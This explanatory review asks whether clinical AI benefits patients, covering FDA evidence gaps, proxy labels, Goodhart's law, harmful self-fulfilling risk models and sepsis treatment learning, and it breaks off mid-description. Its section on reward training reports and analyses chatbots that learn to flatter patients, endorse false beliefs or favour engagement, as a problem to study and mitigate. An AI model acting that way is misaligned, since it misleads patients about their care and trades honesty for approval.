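# Does clinical AI serve patients? Misdirected optimisation, documented failures and decisions under uncertain benefit

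## What it means for clinical AI to serve a patient

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from past data, to inform or make decisions about a patient's diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or access to care. It serves a patient if they end up better off than they would have been without it, for example by living longer, having less pain or being able to do more. For most systems on the market, nobody has published a measurement of this benefit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device on record that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, meaning a study that is entered in a public registry and follows patients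 forward in time. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome was something that matters directly to patients.

The team took its list of devices from the FDA's public database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. A program then searched the FDA's published summary pages for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. Reviewers read the registry entries by hand and sorted each trial by its primary endpoint, the main result it sets out to measure. In 28 of the 34 trials, that was diagnostic accuracy or another technical or physiological result. Three trials measured workflow, and three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Calling all 34 "prospective trials" overstates their design, because the paper itself lists four as retrospective and classes most as observational, meaning that nobody assigned patients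 to have the AI or go without. The three devices in the last group were evaluated on patient outcomes, but that alone does not show that they helped patients.

The method also misses evidence. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the public summaries leave out most of what a manufacturer may submit, and they would normally contain no number for a trial that starts after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched the medical literature by device name, but they did not search systematically for unregistered studies and could not see manufacturers' private ones. Three is therefore best read as a minimum. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier count, found similar numbers. Of 691 devices, six had data from randomised trials and three had data on patient outcomes. That count also relied on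 FDA summaries, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Neither count shows that AI devices are worse tested than other medical devices, because neither included a non-AI comparison group.

The research literature contains more evidence than the regulator's files. *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems* (Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek, 2024) reviews studies that compared clinicians using AI with standard care on outcomes relevant to patients, whether or not a regulator had cleared the system. It includes 18 randomised trials and one cohort study, and 12 of the 19 reported a benefit. However, only four of the trials had a low risk of bias. Only eight of the 19 studies documented adverse events, so there is less evidence on harm than on benefit.

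Clinical AI comes in four main kinds. Risk prediction models estimate a patient's chance of an event such as hospital readmission. Image detection software marks suspected disease on a scan or on live video of the bowel. Treatment recommendation systems propose a drug, a dose or a level of care. Language-model assistants answer questions from clinicians or patients in ordinary prose. Medical Economics' *How AI could change patient care, not replace it* (2026) names ChatGPT Health, Amazon One Medical's Health AI and Claude for Healthcare as examples. The FDA count mostly covers imaging, with radiology accounting for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices. Radiology also accounts for three of the 34 trials.

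Language-model assistants hardly figure in the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. US law leaves administrative software, patient records and some decision support for clinicians outside the agency's remit. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) also found no sign that the FDA had yet authorised any device built on generative AI, the technology behind these assistants. The FDA (2026) was still taking comments until 19 October on how to evaluate such devices. The list keeps growing, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives a later total of more than 1,600.

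### One sepsis alert, from training data to patient

A hypothetical hospital alert for sepsis, with made-up numbers throughout, can illustrate most of the vocabulary for judging clinical AI. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill within days. Every hour, the software uses each inpatient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results to compute the probability of sepsis in the next twelve hours. It messages a nurse if that probability exceeds 20%.

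The hospital wants fewer patients to die of sepsis or go home with badly damaged kidneys. No record shows which patients earlier treatment would have saved, so the developer must train the model on something the records do contain, perhaps the billing code for sepsis. The code is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use to train or judge a system in place of what they want. It is imperfect because clerks assign it after discharge, some patients with sepsis never receive it, and a model trained on records from a hospital that codes generously will learn a broader definition of sepsis than one trained on records from a hospital that codes strictly.

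Developers usually first report how well the model ranks patients by risk, which statisticians call discrimination. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to develop sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is a separate property. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it assigns a 20% risk do develop sepsis. A faulty update that halved every probability would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a patient whose true risk is 30% would now be scored at 15%, below the threshold, and no message would go out.

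A developer can compute both numbers from the records of patients whose care ended years ago. The dividing line for Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, is whether a clinician saw the output while the patient was still under care, because a score cannot change anyone's treatment before then. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that the AUC also pools all patients and leaves out what each one gains or loses.

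Once the alert is running, the hospital can measure its effects, some of which concern the patient more directly than others. Time from alert to antibiotics is a process measure, which tracks what staff or systems do. A fall in blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, could serve as a surrogate endpoint, a result researchers use because they expect it to predict how patients will fare. Being alive and back at home after 90 days, with working kidneys, is a patient outcome. *Is artificial intelligence for medical professionals serving the patients?* (Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek, 2024), a review protocol, follows Germany's health technology assessment institute in defining such outcomes as those that describe how patients feel, how they function and whether they survive.

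One of these measures can improve while another does not. Faster antibiotics do not help a patient whose fever turns out to be viral, and they may cause an allergic reaction. Yet most research uses the measures more distant from the patient, largely because they are quick and cheap to collect. Khan and colleagues cite a finding that only 18% of randomised trials in diabetes had a primary outcome that was important to patients, and they note that a model is easier to train on cholesterol readings than on strokes or lost eyesight. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI decision support in live use, four of them on sepsis, and found consistent improvement in process measures but only limited evidence of benefit to patients.

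Nurses and doctors catch a good deal of sepsis without software, so the benefit and harm of an AI are both measured against the care patients would have received without it. If an alert flags 100 patients with sepsis, and staff would have started antibiotics just as early in 80 of them, earlier treatment can help at most 20, however high the AUC. Likewise, if ten patients on the ward receive antibiotics they did not need, and nine would have received them anyway, the alert caused only one of the unnecessary treatments.

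The last of these is the treatment effect, the difference a treatment makes to a patient's outcome, which is easy to confuse with the patient's risk. One patient with suspected sepsis also has advanced cancer, and has a 40% chance of dying without early antibiotics and a 38% chance with them. Another patient with suspected sepsis is younger and otherwise healthy, and has a 10% chance of dying without them and a 4% chance with them. Early antibiotics lower the younger patient's chance of dying by six percentage points, and the other patient's by two. If the hospital has only one sepsis nurse on duty at night, ranking patients by risk would send the nurse first to the patient with cancer, who benefits less from early treatment.

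### Measuring the difference

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the alert, so measuring its effect requires two groups. Comparing the year after installation with the year before is easy but not very reliable, because the winter may have been milder or the hospital may have started a hygiene campaign. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients (or wards, or whole hospitals) get the alert and which get usual care. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in whether they get the alert, so their difference in deaths estimates its effect.

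A confidence interval expresses how much that luck could matter. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, pooled randomised trials in which AI helped clinicians to interpret heart images or scans, and found a risk ratio of 0.74 for major cardiovascular events such as heart attacks. That is 26% fewer events than under routine care. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with anything from a 42% reduction to a 4% one. (Strictly, the 95% belongs to the method: if researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value.)

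For AI-read electrocardiograms, the ratio for detecting heart failure was 1.22, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.14. That range includes both no difference (a ratio of 1) and a doubling, so the trials did not settle the question, which is different from finding that the software has no effect. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for other problems such as assessors knowing which patients had the AI. Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of their pooled results as low or very low.

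### Whose aims a system carries

People who want different things from the sepsis alert choose its proxy, threshold and endpoint, and a lower threshold suits some of them and burdens others. The patient wants to survive and go home. The nurse wants to miss nothing but doesn't want to answer forty messages a shift. The hospital may want shorter stays and good figures on its sepsis report, an insurer may want lower spending, and the developer may want a product that sells.

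For *AI saves time—but for whom?*, Sauerbrei (2026) interviewed 10 developers and 11 clinicians who used AI in their practice. The developers prioritised system-level efficiency, meaning more patients seen and fewer errors. The clinicians also stressed the relationship between doctor and patient. The two groups did not share a view of what healthcare AI should optimise, which Sauerbrei calls an ethical blind spot.

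Interviews in an earlier doctoral thesis, *The Efficient Doctor-Patient Relationship* (Sauerbrei, 2024), suggest that the aim a clinical AI system ends up serving depends partly on who buys it. One developer hoped to cut the time staff spent reading a patient's video from 45 minutes or more to ten, so that they could get through six patients in an hour. A clinician who expected AI to save a couple of minutes per examination predicted that management would notice, and that "you won't get more time to talk to the patient at all". Another developer described how the same tool could spare patients extra examinations in Britain's National Health Service and generate more of them, for a fee, in the United States. A third worked at a start-up "on a running timeline of 18 months before we go bankrupt" and named commercial pressure as the biggest risk to the product.

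Efficiency can also serve patients. One of the clinicians worked at a cancer centre that was using AI to halve the 31-day limit for starting radiotherapy when a tumour grows fast, and for those patients speed is a large part of good care. The sample is small and grew through interviewees suggesting others, so it can establish that these aims exist and conflict, but not how often one prevails. Payment does little to reconcile them. As Abulibdeh and colleagues note, reimbursement policies cover FDA-cleared devices regardless of evidence on outcomes, so a developer who pays for a long trial may earn nothing from it.

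### Three sources of uncertain benefit

A hospital deciding whether to install the sepsis alert can be unsure of its benefit for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Nobody has measured how most of the 1,357 devices affect patients. This isn't evidence for or against them, because an untested alert may save lives, do nothing or cause harm. A study could find out, and is worth running if the answer justifies the cost.

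Sometimes researchers have measured the effect, but it varies between patients or sites. By a standard statistic, 90% of the variation in results among the heart failure trials that Ong and colleagues pooled came from real differences between the trials rather than chance. Taj and colleagues concluded that the benefit of alerts seems to depend as much on who receives them and what they do in response as on how well the model discriminates. An alert that works in a hospital with a night-time response team may achieve nothing in a hospital without one, even if the software is identical. Published averages are little help to a hospital whose patients did not take part. Only nine of the 34 registered trials in the FDA count reported results for any subgroup, and 42% of those in cardiology excluded pregnant women. The remedy is to measure the effect locally or run trials large enough to show who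 benefits.

People can also agree on every number and still disagree about whether a result, such as a shorter hospital stay, counts as a benefit. Wilhelm and colleagues treat length of stay as relevant to patients, and the better trials in their review include one in which it fell from 13.0 days to 10.3. Abulibdeh and colleagues class it as a process measure unless it is directly linked to a clinical event. The same trial result could therefore count as a patient benefit in one review and a process measure in the other. A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval around the 2.7-day reduction, but it could not settle whether leaving sooner is good for a frail patient who lives alone.

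## Theory: how optimising a proxy departs from patient welfare

A model can predict its proxy very accurately and still direct care to the wrong patients. A model's label is the quantity it learns to predict, and the choice of label largely determines what the finished system does. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), describes two ways an algorithm can be biased. Some algorithms have the right target but miss it for underserved groups. The playbook reports that, far more often, the algorithm is "aimed at the wrong target to begin with".

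### What a model trained on cost learns

Suppose an insurer can offer extra nursing support to a small share of its members and wants to choose those with the greatest medical need. Its records have no column for need, so the developer trains a model to predict what each member's care will cost next year. This is a reasonable first idea, because sicker people do on average receive more care. But people only generate bills when they get treated. To a first approximation:

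spending = need × access

Access here means the dollars of care a person receives per unit of need. It depends on factors such as distance to a clinic, time off work, trust in doctors and how doctors respond to the patient. Training fits the model's predictions as closely as possible to past bills, so the best possible model predicts need multiplied by access. A mildly ill person who sees many specialists can have the same bill as a very ill person who rarely sees a doctor.

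Suppose group A generates $1,000 of spending per unit of need and group B generates $600. A patient in A with 10 units of need has a predicted cost of $10,000. A patient in B reaches the same predicted cost only at 10,000 ÷ 600 = 16.7 units. If everyone above $10,000 receives a nurse, a patient in A with 11 units ($11,000) gets one, but a patient in B with 16 units ($9,600) does not.

The usual calibration checks don't catch this problem, because patients in both groups with a score of $10,000 go on to cost about $10,000. More data would bring the score closer to spending, which is the wrong target. Leaving group membership out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because past bills and procedure codes carry much of the same information. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) expresses the general problem as a formula, in which a label can equal true need on average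 across everyone while being too low for one group and too high for another. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced racial bias in a widely used care-management algorithm to a cost label of this kind.

Adding an input to a model trained on a proxy can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. Suppose two patients each cost $6,000 last year, but one lives beside a hospital and the other lives two hours away. Last year's spending was partly luck, so a model that predicts next year's spending will also use their addresses if it has them. It will predict more for the patient beside the hospital, because people who live there tend to spend more. But that patient is probably healthier, since it takes less illness to run up $6,000 where care is easy to get. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko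 and Goel (2023) prove a general version for models whose predictions are linear in the extra input. If, with the other inputs held fixed, that input rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, then dropping it improves prediction of the true outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models trained to predict cost on a synthetic copy of the care-management data. One used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The simpler model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme. The researchers also show, however, that the usual advice to include every available input holds when the label's error is purely random.

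Diagnosis codes have a similar weakness, as the sepsis alert's billing code suggested. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, could measure it because UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, tested the blood of every participant at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. Among people whose results were in the disease range, 19% of those with diabetes-range blood sugar had no record of the condition, and neither did 62% of those with anaemia-range haemoglobin. The team then trained models to pick out unrecorded people for testing. Models that learned from recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range values than similar models that learned from the blood tests. (One abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and some of these values later returned to normal.)

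The direction of the bias is hard to guess. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a model trained on doctors' diabetes diagnoses understated risk for everyone, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. In the UK Biobank data, doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants and in the most deprived participants, and severity did not explain the difference. A developer who assumed the records always miss illness in disadvantaged patients would have corrected the anaemia model in the wrong direction.

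### Goodhart's law: why harder selection widens the gap

A proxy that describes patients well enough may not be good enough for choosing among them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). People now usually state Goodhart's law as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure".

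Part of the law is plain arithmetic. Write the proxy as welfare plus error:

score = true benefit + error

Suppose the benefit patients would get from the nursing programme is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The error in their scores is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and is independent of the benefit. A patient can score high because of high benefit or positive error, and most patients at the top have some of each. On average, error makes up a fraction of a score's excess over 50 equal to the error variance divided by the total variance, which here is one half.

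| Patients selected | Average score | Average true benefit | True benefit if the measure were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 61.3 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Top 10% | 74.8 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| Top 1% | 87.7 | 68.8 | 76.7 |

Stricter selection still finds patients who benefit more, so the proxy is useful. But the score also overstates their benefit more, by less than 6 points in the top half and by almost 19 in the top 1%. The benefit lost by selecting on the proxy instead of a perfect measure grows too, from about 2 points to almost 8.

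Rare large errors do more damage. Suppose instead that the score is exact for 99 patients in 100, and that a duplicated record adds 100 points to the remaining patient's score. The top 10% by score then have an average benefit of about 66. The top 1% are nearly all patients with duplicated records, so selecting more strictly makes the programme worse, lowering the average benefit to 50, the same as if the insurer had chosen patients at random.

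El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavily optimising a measure depends on how often very large errors occur between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal, and find that the kind of effect stays the same if large values of both are rare enough. These are results about limits, and a hospital would still have to find out how often large errors occur in its own measures.

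Systematic errors also matter more as selection tightens. If groups A and B are equally ill, with many mild cases and few severe ones in each (an exponential distribution of need with a mean of 5 units), the programme enrols 13.5% of group A and 3.6% of group B at a threshold of $10,000, a ratio of just under four to one. If the budget shrinks and the insurer raises the threshold to $20,000, the programme enrols 1.8% of group A and 0.13% of group B, a ratio of more than fourteen to one.

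*Embedded Agency* lists three mechanisms besides arithmetic. A proxy may track the goal over the ordinary range but diverge from it at extremes, as with the duplicated records. It may correlate with the goal without causing it, so that changing the proxy does not advance the goal. Or people may learn to exploit it. According to Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), the social scientist Campbell described this last effect before Goodhart did.

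Medicine had proxies that departed from patient welfare long before it had machine learning. *When Metrics Replace Values* (Chhabra, 2026) describes what happened when US payment and public reporting came to depend on the share of patients who leave an emergency department before a clinician has seen them. Departments put clinicians in the waiting room to give brief assessments, and most patients then went back to waiting. Some departments rushed many patients with mild complaints through ahead of sicker ones, because patients with mild complaints are the most likely to leave. The share of patients leaving unseen fell, but patients' outcomes did not always improve.

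Patient ratings have failed as targets too. The US Medicare agency once used pain scores in setting hospital payments but stopped over concern that this encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids, according to *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*. In *Quantity Over Quality*, Esposito, Selker and Salem (2015) describe two mistaken targets. Starting beta-blockers around surgery and giving intensive insulin to critically ill patients both became official quality measures years before large randomised trials refuted them. Software trained on records from those years, with compliance as its label, would have learned to recommend both.

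### How training on approval produces flattery

A patient tells a chatbot that they have decided to stop taking their blood pressure tablets because they feel fine. Good care means disagreeing, since high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. A warm reply that supports the decision may well be more pleasant to read. If a developer trains the chatbot on people's ratings, even a small difference in pleasantness can greatly change how the chatbot behaves.

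The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters choose the reply they prefer from each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores reproduces the raters' odds of preferring one reply to the other. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known ideal solution, which multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and rescales. A larger β means that training favours high-scoring replies more strongly.

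Training on raters' mild preference for agreement can produce a chatbot that almost always agrees. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees with the patient (odds of 1.5 to 1), the untrained chatbot agrees 20% of the time, and all agreeing replies earn the same reward. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The chatbot agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

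Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases a behaviour exactly when, among the original model's replies, the behaviour correlates with higher (exponentiated) reward. The effect nearly vanishes if the original model almost never agrees with a user's false belief, because there is little for training to amplify. They also used public reward models to score replies to general-knowledge questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. On 30–40% of these prompts, agreement scored higher on average than correction. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot correct people more often, if the raters reward correction.

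How often people prefer sycophantic replies is less clear than it seemed a few years ago. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the user was right before counting agreement as a fault. In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on a public website favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries slightly disfavoured it. The bias therefore depends heavily on whom the developer asks and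 how. The study did not train models on the data, so it does not show how much flattery these margins would produce.

Patients' ratings of their own conversations may be an especially poor source of feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the mistake will prefer the reply that repeats it. A patient also gives the rating straight away, long before a stroke could show that the advice was bad. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after it became excessively flattering. Training is not the only cause of flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points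 across 14 models, which matters for assistants that remember a patient's history.

The training signal and the commercial incentive are separate things. The training signal is the set of numbers used to adjust the model. The commercial incentive is whatever earns the developer money, such as long conversations, and it affects the model only through people's decisions about which signal to use or which version to release. A charity with no commercial motive could train a chatbot on patients' ratings and still produce a chatbot that flatters them, while a company that profits from long conversations could train its model on corrections by doctors.

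Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, similarly distinguish helpfulness, the target developers work towards, from sustained engagement, the commercial signal. They argue that both favour continued interaction over the friction that good psychological support often needs. If a developer did use engagement as the reward, the same algebra would apply to any reply that brings people back. An anxious patient who is reassured every evening may keep returning without becoming less anxious. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe the underlying mistake as predicting one thing while hoping for another, since people can click mindlessly on things they do not want. The argument about incentives doesn't establish that any particular developer trains on engagement, which would take evidence about its training.

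### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

The most direct remedy is a better label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test that developers can run on a dataset before choosing a label. The test flagged a difference between high-risk Black and white patients when costs defined risk, but found no significant difference when active chronic conditions did. However, a record can count a chronic condition only after someone has diagnosed it, so this label still depends partly on access to care. The blood tests in UK Biobank avoid that problem but require testing everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in only a small subset of patients and using it to check which inputs help.

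Averaging several measures reduces errors that are unrelated to each other. If the insurer in the table above averaged four scores with independent errors of the same size, the true benefit of its top 1% would rise from 68.8 to 73.8, out of a possible 76.7. But costs, clinic visits and diagnosis codes all depend on access to care, so averaging them would leave that shared error in place. Chhabra recommends bundles of measures centred on patient outcomes, rotating incentives and set dates for review or retirement, which together also make gaming harder. Someone must still decide how to weight the measures, for example how much a point of pain relief counts against a day in hospital.

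Hard constraints rule out some results however well they score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. In the blood pressure example, this change subtracts about 0.4 from the score of every agreeing reply, which cancels the raters' preference for agreement. The chatbot still gives bad advice by agreeing 20% of the time, as it did before training. The method also needs software that can detect when a patient's belief is false and when a reply endorses it. This software makes mistakes, and training against it may teach the chatbot to exploit them, for instance by endorsing a false belief by omission.

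Developers can also write down the values they want a model to follow and have another model grade its replies against them. Williams and colleagues propose a clinical constitution, written with health professions and patients, because general principles such as "be helpful" do not specify when a model should withhold reassurance. Written rules have the advantage that clinicians and regulators can dispute them. But the grading model is a proxy for the document, and a reward model trained on its grades is a proxy for the grading model.

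The wording of grading criteria also affects how a model behaves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small model on criteria for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause problems. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. The difference was modest but appeared for all 20 values.

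### If every measure is a proxy

An obvious objection is that this argument applies to all proxies, including good ones, and not just to those used in clinical AI. Survival for 90 days is a proxy for a good recovery, and a quality-of-life questionnaire is a proxy for quality of life. Hospitals could not act without proxies. Targets also do some good. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on waiting-time targets in New Zealand's emergency departments, notes that the studies that exposed the targets' perverse effects also found genuine improvements.

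The objection is right, so the question becomes how far a given proxy can be trusted under a given amount of optimisation pressure. A cost prediction may be adequate for setting next year's budget, where nobody's care depends on an individual score, but inadequate for assigning a nurse to the 1% of patients with the highest scores. The answer depends on how large the rare errors are, whether they fall on particular groups, and whether anyone can gain by causing them.

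Tests on all patients together can miss these problems. In the example behind the table, score and true benefit have a correlation of 0.71 across the whole population, which many developers would consider good, yet error accounts for half of the gap between the top 1%'s scores and the average. Jeong and colleagues found that the choice of test can also mislead. Among their boosting models (a common type of machine learning) for anaemia, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting anaemia-range haemoglobin at enrolment. A more informative check is to draw a random sample from the patients the system would select, measure their need directly, and repeat this whenever the threshold tightens.

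## Theory: how accurate predictions can lead to worse treatment

Even a model trained on the right label, such as survival, can make care worse. It predicts what will probably happen to a patient who receives the same care as similar patients did in the past. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know how much it would change the outcome, and even a very accurate prediction may contain no information about that.

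### Risk and benefit

The benefit of a treatment is the difference between a patient's chance of survival with it and without it, and an ordinary risk model may estimate neither chance. If half of the similar patients in the records received the treatment, the model estimates a mix of the two chances, weighted by how often doctors gave the treatment in the past.

Ranking patients by risk still works if the treatment reduces everyone's risk by about the same fraction. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by only one. Cholesterol-lowering drugs roughly fit this pattern, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025).

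Ranking patients by risk fails when the fraction of risk that treatment removes varies between them. In the earlier example of two patients with suspected sepsis and one night nurse, the ranking put the patient with advanced cancer first, but early antibiotics removed only a twentieth of that patient's risk and more than half of the younger patient's.

*Precision medicine in sepsis* (Martin-Loeches and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes prognostic information, which concerns a patient's likely outcome, from predictive information, which concerns who gains from a treatment. To prove that a blood test is predictive, researchers must show in a randomised trial, using an analysis planned in advance, that the treatment's effect varies with the test result. A significant effect in one subgroup but not in another isn't enough. For example, a later analysis of the VANISH trial suggested that hydrocortisone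 might harm sepsis patients with one pattern of gene activity, but the subgroups were small and the finding has not become a rule for prescribing.

### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who will live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now gives it only to patients it does not help. The patients it would have helped die even sooner without it, which makes the model's predictions seem accurate.

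The usual accuracy measure can hide the harm. Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients, and 80% survive in group A and 40% in group B. A model predicts these rates correctly. The hospital then withholds treatment from patients whose predicted survival is below 50%, and survival in group B falls to 20%.

| | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0.71 |
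| Only group A treated | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.80 |

The AUC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. At first there are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 4,800 correctly, and 4,000 are ties between members of the same group, so the AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) ÷ 9,600 = 0.71. Under the rule, it ranks 6,400 of 10,000 pairs correctly and ties on 3,200, which gives 0.80. The model appears to have improved because 20 more of every 100 patients in group B have died.

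Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases form a whole class. They call a model, together with its treatment threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They call it harmful to a group if that group's outcomes become worse than under the old policy. Their proof covers a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and makes three assumptions:

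- Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- The new rule treats one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the rule gives treatment to patients with good predicted survival, and treatment improves survival in both groups, the model will be self-fulfilling. It will also be harmful if everyone received treatment before, because patients with poor predicted survival lose a treatment that helped them. These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so even excellent validation results cannot rule out the problem.

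Only one group's treatment changes, so under these assumptions anyone who knows the old policy can tell from a change in AUC whether that group's outcomes improved. The result in the table comes from van Amsterdam and colleagues.

| Whom the new rule treats | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
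| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row includes a common kind of success. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors start treating the high-risk group, and its rate falls to 30%. The AUC drops from 0.71 to 0.57 because the two groups now have similar outcomes. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would switch it off, and the high-risk group's heart attack rate would rise again.

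In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of some of these models rose by more than 0.1. Real wards are more complicated than these simulations, since doctors treat some patients and not others, use many features and override advice. The theorem shows that good discrimination does not prove a model is safe to use, but it does not estimate how often models cause this harm.

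### Why a useful model loses its calibration

A model can lose its calibration whether it harms or helps patients, so poor calibration is not a reliable sign of harm. The harmful model in the worked case predicts 40% survival for group B, but only 20% now survive. The heart attack model is beneficial, yet it predicts a 60% risk for patients whose risk is now 30% because of treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, using it has made no difference to outcomes. The argument is short. If the model gives group B a 40% chance of survival and is calibrated at both times, then 40% of group B survive at both times. Either their treatment did not change, or it changed and had no effect. (If different kinds of patient share a score, harm to some could cancel out benefit to others, so calibration could also hide real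 changes.)

Retraining a model on recent data, the usual response to lost calibration, can therefore lead to worse treatment. The retrained heart attack model would predict a 30% risk for the high-risk group without accounting for the treatment that lowered it. If the threshold for treatment is 40%, these patients would no longer qualify, and their risk would return to 60%.

### Learning treatments from old records

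Some systems recommend treatments directly. The best-known is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It advises on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. Doctors disagree widely about how much of each to give.

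The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which series of actions earns the highest total reward. A program that learns a game can play millions of rounds and lose most of them. Nobody can let software experiment on patients like that, so it had to learn from 17,083 past admissions to five intensive care units at one American hospital. The method has four parts:

- **States.** The team divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort each step into one of 750 groups of similar patients.
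- **Actions.** Five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible choices at each step.
- **Reward.** A patient's record earned +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
- **Transitions.** The records show how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action.

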